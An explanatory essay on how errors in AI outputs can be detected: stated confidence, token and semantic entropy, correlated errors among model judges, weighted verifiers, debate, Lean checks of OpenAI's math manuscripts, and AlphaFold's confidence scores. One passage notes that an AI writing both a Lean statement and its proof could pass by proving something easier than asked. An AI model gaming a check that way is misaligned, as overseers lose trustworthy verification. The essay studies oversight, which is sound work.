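Suppose a chatbot says that two medicines are safe together, and you can't reach a pharmacist. You could ask the chatbot how sure it is, ask it the same question again, or show its answer to another company's chatbot. All three are quick and almost free. Researchers have measured how well these methods, and others that use a model's internal numbers, separate right answers from wrong ones.

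### How sure are you?

The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that this is different from calibration. A calibrated system that reports the same confidence in every answer has an AUROC of 0.5.

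The confidence figures that some leading models give when asked are neither well calibrated nor very informative. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence figures fell between 90% and 100%, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

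Stated confidence seems to track accuracy more closely in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five such models, and 0.48 for the others. But overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

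Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly, just as they can train it to guess. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a reward that penalised confident errors led a model to express low confidence in most of its wrong answers, without making its reasoning less accurate. Giving that reward requires someone to know which answers are right.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in four families of small open models. The models were moderately confident about facts they got right and most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36. Reversing the signal would make it quite useful, since 0.28 would become 0.72, but you can't tell whether to reverse a new model's confidence until you have checked some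 of its answers.

### What a supervisor can't see in the text

Mason and Anand argue that the problem lies in what the supervisor sees. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. Their first theorem is that a model whose response depends only on the question can't do both reliably. To do the right thing with a probability of at least 0.9 in each case, its probabilities of answering and declining would have to add up to at least 1.8, but their sum can't exceed 1.

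The theorem is correct but rules out less than it seems to. If the study exists, the model may have read about it in training. The theorem matters most for facts that the training text doesn't settle.

The second theorem concerns the supervisor who rewards the model's answers, and it allows the model to look things up. It assumes that the supervisor sees only the text and lacks the resources to verify it. Under these assumptions, a summary of Dr Yamamoto's findings earns the same reward whether it is accurate or invented, so training can't teach the model to give that summary only when it is accurate. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

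The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that checking takes too much effort. It therefore doesn't cover a second model that has the real study in its training text, since that model could check the summary with almost no effort. The theorem also doesn't rule out clues in the text itself. In Mason and Anand's experiment, invented answers tended to be longer.

Their remedy is to give the supervisor the model's token entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens, the entropy is

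−(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + …).

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. Mason and Anand gave four small models 100 questions with known answers and 100 that had none, many about invented people or diseases. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, and they used it to choose which responses to verify. With no verification, 75.8% of the responses were right.

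| How the responses to verify were chosen | 10% verified | 20% verified | 30% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By token entropy, with a look-up for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

The first row assumes that every error found gets corrected. Entropy is clearly better than chance and somewhat better than length. But in every row, the signal only helped decide where to look, and something other than the model did the verifying.

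It also failed on citations, where the models' confidence was higher for invented references than for real ones. An invented reference only has to follow the usual format, while a real one requires particular names and dates. A refusal such as "I don't know" can also be mistaken for a confident answer, because both have low entropy.

Written reasoning can make token probabilities less useful. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning usually made their token probabilities less well calibrated. For one model on mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 5 percentage points to 20. This is probably because a model that has written an argument for an answer then gives that answer a high probability, whether or not the argument is sound. By contrast, reasoning made agreement among repeated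 answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons.

### Asking again

Comparing just two answers cut the errors of four leading models on SimpleQA by at least a third. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They had a model answer each question ten times and used another program to group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They then calculated the entropy of the groups.

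For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. If seven out of ten answers were KRAS G12C and three were KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were from 2023. The method sometimes raised false alarms, such as when some answers gave a full date and others only the year. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the approach to work for models that have only learned to predict text. It argues that these models should usually be calibrated over meanings, but that preference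 tuning and reinforcement learning can break this calibration.

Farquhar and colleagues said that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, not those a model makes systematically. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much detection differs between the two. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, calculated from their results. Tan and colleagues trained the probes to recognise errors from a model's internal activity.

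| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, with a second probe on another model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy misses repeated errors almost by definition, because sixteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but about as many repeated ones.

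The probe does surprisingly well on repeated errors, but it learned from answers that someone had already marked right or wrong, so it contains information that the model's own samples don't. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC for repeated errors fell to 0.75. Asking the model to assess its own answer also did better than chance, so a different question can sometimes reveal a mistake that the model repeats when resampled.

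### Checks that respond to gaps

A model that assesses an answer may check whether there is enough information to produce it, rather than whether that information is justified. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added an unsupported statement to school mathematics problems. One problem contained no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't work out a total in dollars because it had no financial information. When the question began with the claim that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

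Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters pointed out the gap 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added statement was usable. Madiraju concedes that this isn't necessarily a mistake. He had invented the statements but not shown them to be false, and nobody had told the models to reject them. A person given the same question might reasonably do the sum too.

A smaller experiment is more worrying. When Madiraju deleted a number from late in a worked solution, one of the models still reached the right answer 98% of the time. When he instead replaced the number with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem, it recovered only 35% of the time. Across the whole experiment, it flagged about a third of the wrong numbers.

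He also used the models as judges, asking them whether the answer followed from the worked solution. They passed 78% to 99% of the solutions from which he had deleted a step, which is defensible when a reader can fill in the step. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact and only 2% of intact ones, so it detected some inventions but missed most of them. Telling a model to check first does not reliably fix this. One such instruction cut one model's accuracy on answerable questions from 61% to 39%.

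### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is most useful if it makes mistakes on different questions from the first, or at least makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

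| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The overlap was larger for models that came from the same company, shared a basic architecture or were similar in size. It was also larger for more accurate models, even after allowing for those factors. Company names can be a poor guide to which models share errors. Models from Google and the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

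Agreement between two models is still some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would have a 98% chance of being right. If they were both wrong on 10% of questions and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the chance would be 92%.

Shared errors also distort a judge's assessment of other models. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This judge gave credit for wrong answers that it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. This is a problem for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

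Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges and a correlation of ρ, the votes contain about as much evidence as

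n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes, which for these three is 1.4. A majority vote raised accuracy only from 92% to 93%. On a second test, of safety preferences, it was right 68% of the time, which was worse than the judges' average of 71%.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference labels. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, but 4% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabeled pairs, all three judges will usually be right and be marked wrong, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.4 between their measured errors. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference for ten weaker judges, but the effect is larger for accurate ones. Wrong labels may also explain part of Kim's finding that better models share more errors.

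Shared errors put a limit on voting. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that if every judge has accuracy p, and their underlying judgments have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6 in their data. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority will still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many models vote. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so letting it vote with itself gained almost nothing.

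On a law exam in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

### Better ways to combine models

Weighting the votes can do much better. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a language model write 100 answers to each question, then used 33 other models to score them. Their method, Weaver, estimates how accurate each verifier is, mostly from how often the verifiers agree. In the simplest case, where two verifiers with accuracies a and b make unrelated errors and do equally well on right and wrong answers,

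2 × rate of agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1).

Suppose the first and second of three verifiers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. If all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%, which we can work out without knowing any of the correct answers.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
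| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| At least one of 100 answers right | 91.9% |

This large gain shows that imperfect verifiers can add a lot of information when their strengths differ. Weaver also needs correct answers for about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the model's answers are right. Its weak point is the assumption that the verifiers' errors are unrelated. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often, and the formula counts that agreement as accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier added less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

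In a debate, two models defend different answers and a weaker model or a person decides between them, which gives each debater a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, researchers at Anthropic tested it in 2024 with questions about a science fiction story that the debaters could read. Model judges that couldn't read the story were right 76% of the time after a debate between persuasive models, and 54% of the time without a debate.

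A judge in a debate has an advantage over the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who heard an argument for only one answer. But AI judges can favour the longer argument or the debater who speaks last. The debaters had the story, so each could expose the other's false claims about it. However, two debaters who had learned the same falsehood would have no reason to challenge it.

### What has to differ

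Stated confidence, token entropy and agreement among repeated answers detect uncertainty, which catches many errors because models are often uncertain when they are wrong. Probes, second models and debates can sometimes detect an error that the first model makes with full confidence, but only by using information that the first model didn't use. The probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, the debate judge heard from models that had read the story, and a second model may have learned from different text.

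Suppose an old leaflet wrongly said two medicines were safe together, and hundreds of websites copied it. A model trained on those sites may give the same answer every time, with high confidence and low entropy. Its consistency, confidence and entropy would look the same if the answer were true, so they can't change the odds that it is, though a newer leaflet could.

If the second chatbot disagrees with the first, at least one is wrong, and you have good reason to wait for the pharmacist. The two could also agree on a wrong answer, because they may have learned from the same websites.

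## What was found when unchecked outputs were checked later?

Some outputs get an independent check only after publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day. Two other cases show what a later check can add when someone has planned for it. One is a set of ten research problems from February 2026, and the other is the protein predictions of a program called AlphaFold.

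### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says it obtained most results by one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, and people edited the write-up of that result for readability.

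International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, and the model may also have solved some that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. So 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, isn't the model's success rate.

Readers also can't tell how the model failed on the problems it didn't solve. A model that reported failure on 3,000 problems would be far more trustworthy than one that produced 3,000 plausible but false proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

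OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that it has not endorsed them. The group's advice on how to release the proofs is not evidence that they are correct.

### What Lean checks

OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. If a proof needs two terms to cancel but one has the wrong sign, Lean rejects the proof, even if the accompanying paper is convincing.

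Lean's kernel is about as independent as a check can be, because a fault in it would come from a bug in its code, which has nothing to do with why language models make mistakes. But Lean checks only the proof of the statement it is given, so someone has to make sure that statement is the one people meant.

In ordinary mathematics, there is no number x for which 1/x = 0. But Lean's main mathematical library gives every division an answer, and by convention sets 1/0 equal to 0. Someone who enters the claim "there is a number x for which 1/x = 0" can therefore prove it in one line, by choosing x = 0. The proof contains no error, but the statement doesn't mean in Lean what it means in a textbook. A formal theorem can also include an extra condition that makes it much easier to prove, or a condition that nothing satisfies, so that the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing.

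A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way. New problem statements go through careful review, and a program verifies the solutions. This division matters most when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because it can then succeed by proving something easier than people asked for.

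A Lean proof can also be correct without supporting the paper it comes with. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean's kernel has not checked the written proof, which mathematicians have been trying to learn from.

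Translating a proof into Lean can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Most of the length came from a deep result that the proof relied on and that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

### How much of the release has a Lean proof?

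Infobae and Techno-Science report that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, a figure Infobae takes from OpenAI's repository. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) instead counts Lean versions for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that about 50% of the results were released without full verification.

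These figures may well count different things. If there is one main result per family, 42% is about 156 results, 29 more than the count of 127. OpenAI has promised to keep adding Lean proofs, so the higher figure may be more recent, or it may include proofs that cover only part of a result. "Without full verification" is also less specific than "without a Lean proof", since people may have checked some results by hand. The repository's 42% is the best figure for Lean proofs. On any of these counts, between half and two-thirds of the results lacked a complete check by computer.

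The results that Lean has not accepted are probably less reliable than the release as a whole. Suppose 37 of the 372 main results (10%) are wrong and Lean has accepted 156 correct ones. The 37 errors would then all be among the other 216 results, or 17% of them. Some correct proofs have not been formalised in Lean only because they rely on long background theories, but other proofs may be missing because an attempt to formalise them exposed a gap.

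### The withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. The revisions therefore addressed both mathematical faults and presentation. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, and press reports of the release mention no other withdrawals or revisions.

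It isn't clear who found the first errors. According to Fakti, OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that experts detected the error and that the withdrawals followed. Neither outlet names the person who noticed it. The two accounts could both be true if outside experts and OpenAI's staff were reading the same manuscripts that day. Whatever checks OpenAI made before publication missed the error, and somebody found it within a day of release.

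Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that a mistake had spread across several manuscripts. He thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the results that had Lean proofs. That would have delayed some correct results but spared mathematicians from working out which of several hundred papers to read with suspicion.

OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. In late October it said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, and the committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Nobody outside the committee can test the claim yet.

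### Why the known errors are a minimum

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but the error rate may be higher because people can report an error only if they have read the manuscript closely enough to notice it. Suppose that specialists have read a tenth of the manuscripts closely and noticed half of the fatal errors in them. Three known failures would then suggest about 60 in the whole release, or 8%. These reading and detection rates are invented, but nobody has published real ones.

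Errors in the proofs may often go undetected because many of the papers are hard to read, and some are more than 100 pages long. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

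In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician describes trying a quicker check by asking ChatGPT about the release. The reply described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. This is weak evidence against the result, because a model may well reject a new argument it can't evaluate, whether or not the argument is sound. Nobody has measured how often this model rejects correct proofs of that kind.

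Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. His forecast is informed and seems sensible, but it doesn't include an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. He chose the manuscripts by subject and read them for interest, so his count can't provide an error rate either.

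A random audit could estimate the error rate among the roughly 216 families without a Lean proof. Auditors would draw 50 of these families by lot and pay specialists to check each main proof from beginning to end. If the specialists found no fatal errors, the 3/n rule would put the error rate in this group below about 6%. If they found five, the best estimate would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. Drawing families instead of single manuscripts would reduce the chance of counting one mistake several times, as a count of withdrawals does with the sign error.

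The organisers could also slip in a few proofs with known faults to find out how many errors the specialists miss. Such an audit would be slow and expensive, but it would take only a fraction of the work of checking everything. It would also give readers some information about the papers nobody had opened, which even a long list of corrections can't do.

### First Proof

Eight months earlier, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians had set up a smaller test called First Proof. They published ten problems from their own research that they had already solved, and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week so that no model could have found the answers in its training text. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

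OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and published its attempts. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. After consulting experts, OpenAI at first thought that six of the ten published attempts were probably right. After the First Proof team released its commentary and other mathematicians looked at the attempts, OpenAI concluded that one of those six, the attempt on Problem 2, was wrong. It still thought that at least five had a high chance of being correct.

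One error among six answers is a very rough measure of how often a proof is wrong after its publisher and some experts have decided that it is probably right. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. But the result is some evidence about a rate that the October release leaves unknown. It also shows that experts' favourable first impressions are an imperfect check on long proofs in specialised fields.

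*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system offered solutions to six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts who assessed each solution judged it correct, although they were not unanimous about one. Both companies therefore had a similar number of probable successes, but readers of Google's answers had far fewer wrong ones to weed out because its system had declined to answer four problems. Six successes out of six are still compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

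Ten problems, hand-picked by their authors, can't represent mathematics. The models have also changed a good deal since February, so the results are weak evidence of the success rate of the model that produced the October manuscripts. The method still applies. The questions came from outside the company, their number was fixed in advance, and the answers existed before the models started, so no one could quietly drop the failures.

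### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold, a learned system from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. A public database contains more than 200 million AlphaFold predictions, roughly a thousand times as many structures as experimenters have measured, so almost all of the predictions are unchecked.

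Users knew much more about the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions than mathematicians knew about that of the 722 manuscripts. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a trial called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes without seeing the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports that in the 2020 trial, AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8.

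AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours will match an experiment. The true score is the average of the percentages of those distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Developers trained AlphaFold to predict this score using proteins whose structures had been measured, then tested it on thousands of newer structures. On average, pLDDT tracked the measured accuracy well.

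AlphaFold's confidence score differs from a chatbot's answer about how sure it is, because experiments determined what counted as a correct score. But the score covers only distances to nearby residues, so two halves of a protein can each be nearly perfect and score above 90 while the angle between them is badly wrong. AlphaFold estimates such errors separately, and a user who looks only at the first score will miss that estimate.

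In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps made by passing X-rays through protein crystals. Each map shows where a protein's electrons are, and researchers usually build a model of the protein to fit it. The team calculated its maps without using the published models, which kept errors in those models from influencing the result.

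Many of AlphaFold's predictions matched the maps remarkably closely, but their average correlation with the maps was 0.56, against 0.86 for the published models. Correcting for gradual bending across the whole protein raised the predictions' average to 0.67, so part of the disagreement came from distortion over long distances. Even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had typical errors about twice as large as those of good experimental structures, and about 10% of them had errors that made them unusable for detailed work such as drug design.

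AlphaFold's errors don't explain all of the disagreement, because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. The team found that pairs of experimental structures of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while predictions differed from experiment by 1.0. The version of AlphaFold they tested also didn't account for the drugs, metals and other small molecules that can change a protein's shape when they bind to it.

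AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how small molecules bind to proteins. Researchers soon tested whether its good record would extend to unfamiliar cases. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the pocket where a protein normally holds ATP, removing the parts that bind it. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still tended to put ATP in the pocket. The researchers judged from chemistry that ATP should no longer bind there, but did not measure the altered proteins. *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025) supports their concern about unfamiliar cases. It compared predictions with measured structures and found that the accuracy of such systems fell as the test cases became less like the training data.

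### What the checks changed

| Case | Known about reliability beforehand | What the later check changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for a third to two-fifths of the main results, but no error rate for the others | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14, but there is still no error rate |
| First Proof | OpenAI thought six of its ten answers were probably right | OpenAI concluded that one of the six was wrong |
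| AlphaFold | Blind trials, and a confidence score tested against experiments | Researchers estimated how often high scores go with serious errors, and found errors that the score doesn't cover |

Readers can use the AlphaFold study to judge predictions that nobody has checked, whereas the withdrawals only warn them off three particular manuscripts. A biologist who looks up a new protein and finds a score of 95 can expect the local shape to be about right, allow for roughly a one in ten chance of a serious error, and plan an experiment if a drug depends on the details. The one in ten figure comes from proteins that form crystals, so she should trust it less for one that doesn't. A mathematician reading a manuscript without a Lean proof has no comparable figure for the chance of a serious error.

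Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against later measurements partly because experimenters keep measuring proteins for their own reasons, and each new structure is a test that AlphaFold's developers did not choose. Mathematicians have no similar steady supply of independent answers, so someone has to read each new proof or translate it into Lean. In October, computer runs on about 4,000 problems produced more proofs in a few weeks than the available readers could check.

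## Is a true belief taken from an unchecked output knowledge?

Suppose that one of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains a true theorem with a sound proof, that nobody has checked it, and that a student believes the theorem because she read it there. Her belief is true, but that isn't enough to make it knowledge, since someone who correctly guesses a coin toss doesn't know how the coin will land. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires, and the student knows the theorem on some of their accounts but not on others.

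### Reliability without understanding

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to show that the process is reliable, or even think about it. Graham's default right to rely on one's eyes is similar, though it also requires a history of selection. On Goldman's view, someone who believes the receipt app's correct total could know the fare without having heard of neural networks or the accountant's 97%.

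Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations that take too many steps for anyone to follow. On their view, computational reliabilism, a belief based on a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can trace how it got there. Unlike Goldman, they also expect people to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They list four kinds of reason, which might look like this for the receipt app:

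- **Verification and validation:** engineers confirm that the program does what they designed it to do, and the accountant compares its totals with the paper receipts.
- **Robustness analysis:** someone photographs the same receipt creased or in poor light and sees whether the total changes.
- **Past use:** other firms report how often the app has succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge that the method suits the task.

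None of this requires interpreting the weights, but such evidence supports a system only in conditions that someone has thought to try. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a scene as a toaster whatever else is in it. A classifier with an excellent record could still fail the first time someone places the patch in a scene.

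*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) calls an algorithm reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators", such as performance measures and expert competence. This seems to confuse reliability with signs of reliability. A team could follow every good practice and still produce an app that misreads half of all handwritten bills.

In another paper, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) defends the view against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thinks a wild error counts against an algorithm however rarely it happens. Suppose the app misreads only one receipt in a thousand, but reads that one as £43 million. Humphreys has a point, because such an error may reveal a fault that will do more damage on new kinds of receipt. But for receipts like those already checked, the error rate of one in a thousand includes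 this error.

### The user and the stakes

An app has no beliefs about taxi fares, so a reliabilist has to assess the whole process that produces a person's belief. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) makes this point with the example of a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers. The current map works for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the source may not be solid. An officer who has learned this will distrust the map there, but an untrained officer may still trust it.

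Suppose the map gives 1,000 readings, of which 100 are wrong. Contaminated laboratories produced 150 of the readings, including 80 of the wrong ones. The untrained officer believes all 1,000 and is right 90% of the time. The trained officer ignores those 150 and is right about 98% of the time on the other 850. Both officers rely on the same robot, but the trained officer may be the only one whose process is reliable enough for knowledge.

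Most officers can't assess the robot themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The developers would give the certifiers a list of the main design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency.

They also argue that the reliability required for knowledge rises with the stakes, and illustrate this with a well-known pair of cases. You drive to the bank on a Friday to make a deposit, see a long queue, remember that the bank opens on Saturdays and decide to come back. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing it would be a disaster, they may say you don't know until you have checked the hours.

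Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers dispute this reading, and it has an odd consequence. Two officers with the same training could read the same map, one to decide where to park and the other to decide whether to enter without a suit. On this reading, the first might know that the room is clean while the second does not. It seems simpler to say that they are equally well informed and that only the second has a reason to check further.

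### Which outputs belong together?

Your taxi receipt belongs to many classes, and the app may have a different reliability in each. Philosophers call the question of which one counts the generality problem. Suppose that the accountant's 200 checks included 12 taxi receipts, one of them creased:

| Class | Checked | Right | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All receipts | 200 | 194 | 6% |
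| Taxi receipts | 12 | 12 | 22% |
| Creased taxi receipts | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Your receipt | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Narrower classes contain cases more like your receipt, but fewer of them have been checked. In the narrowest class, which contains only your receipt, the app is right either always or never. Under reliabilism, a belief would then be justified exactly when it was true, so requiring justification would add nothing to requiring truth.

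A sensible way to estimate the risk is to use the narrowest class that has enough checks. But this doesn't solve the problem for Goldman's theory, because there justification depends on the process's actual reliability, not on which receipts the accountant happened to sample.

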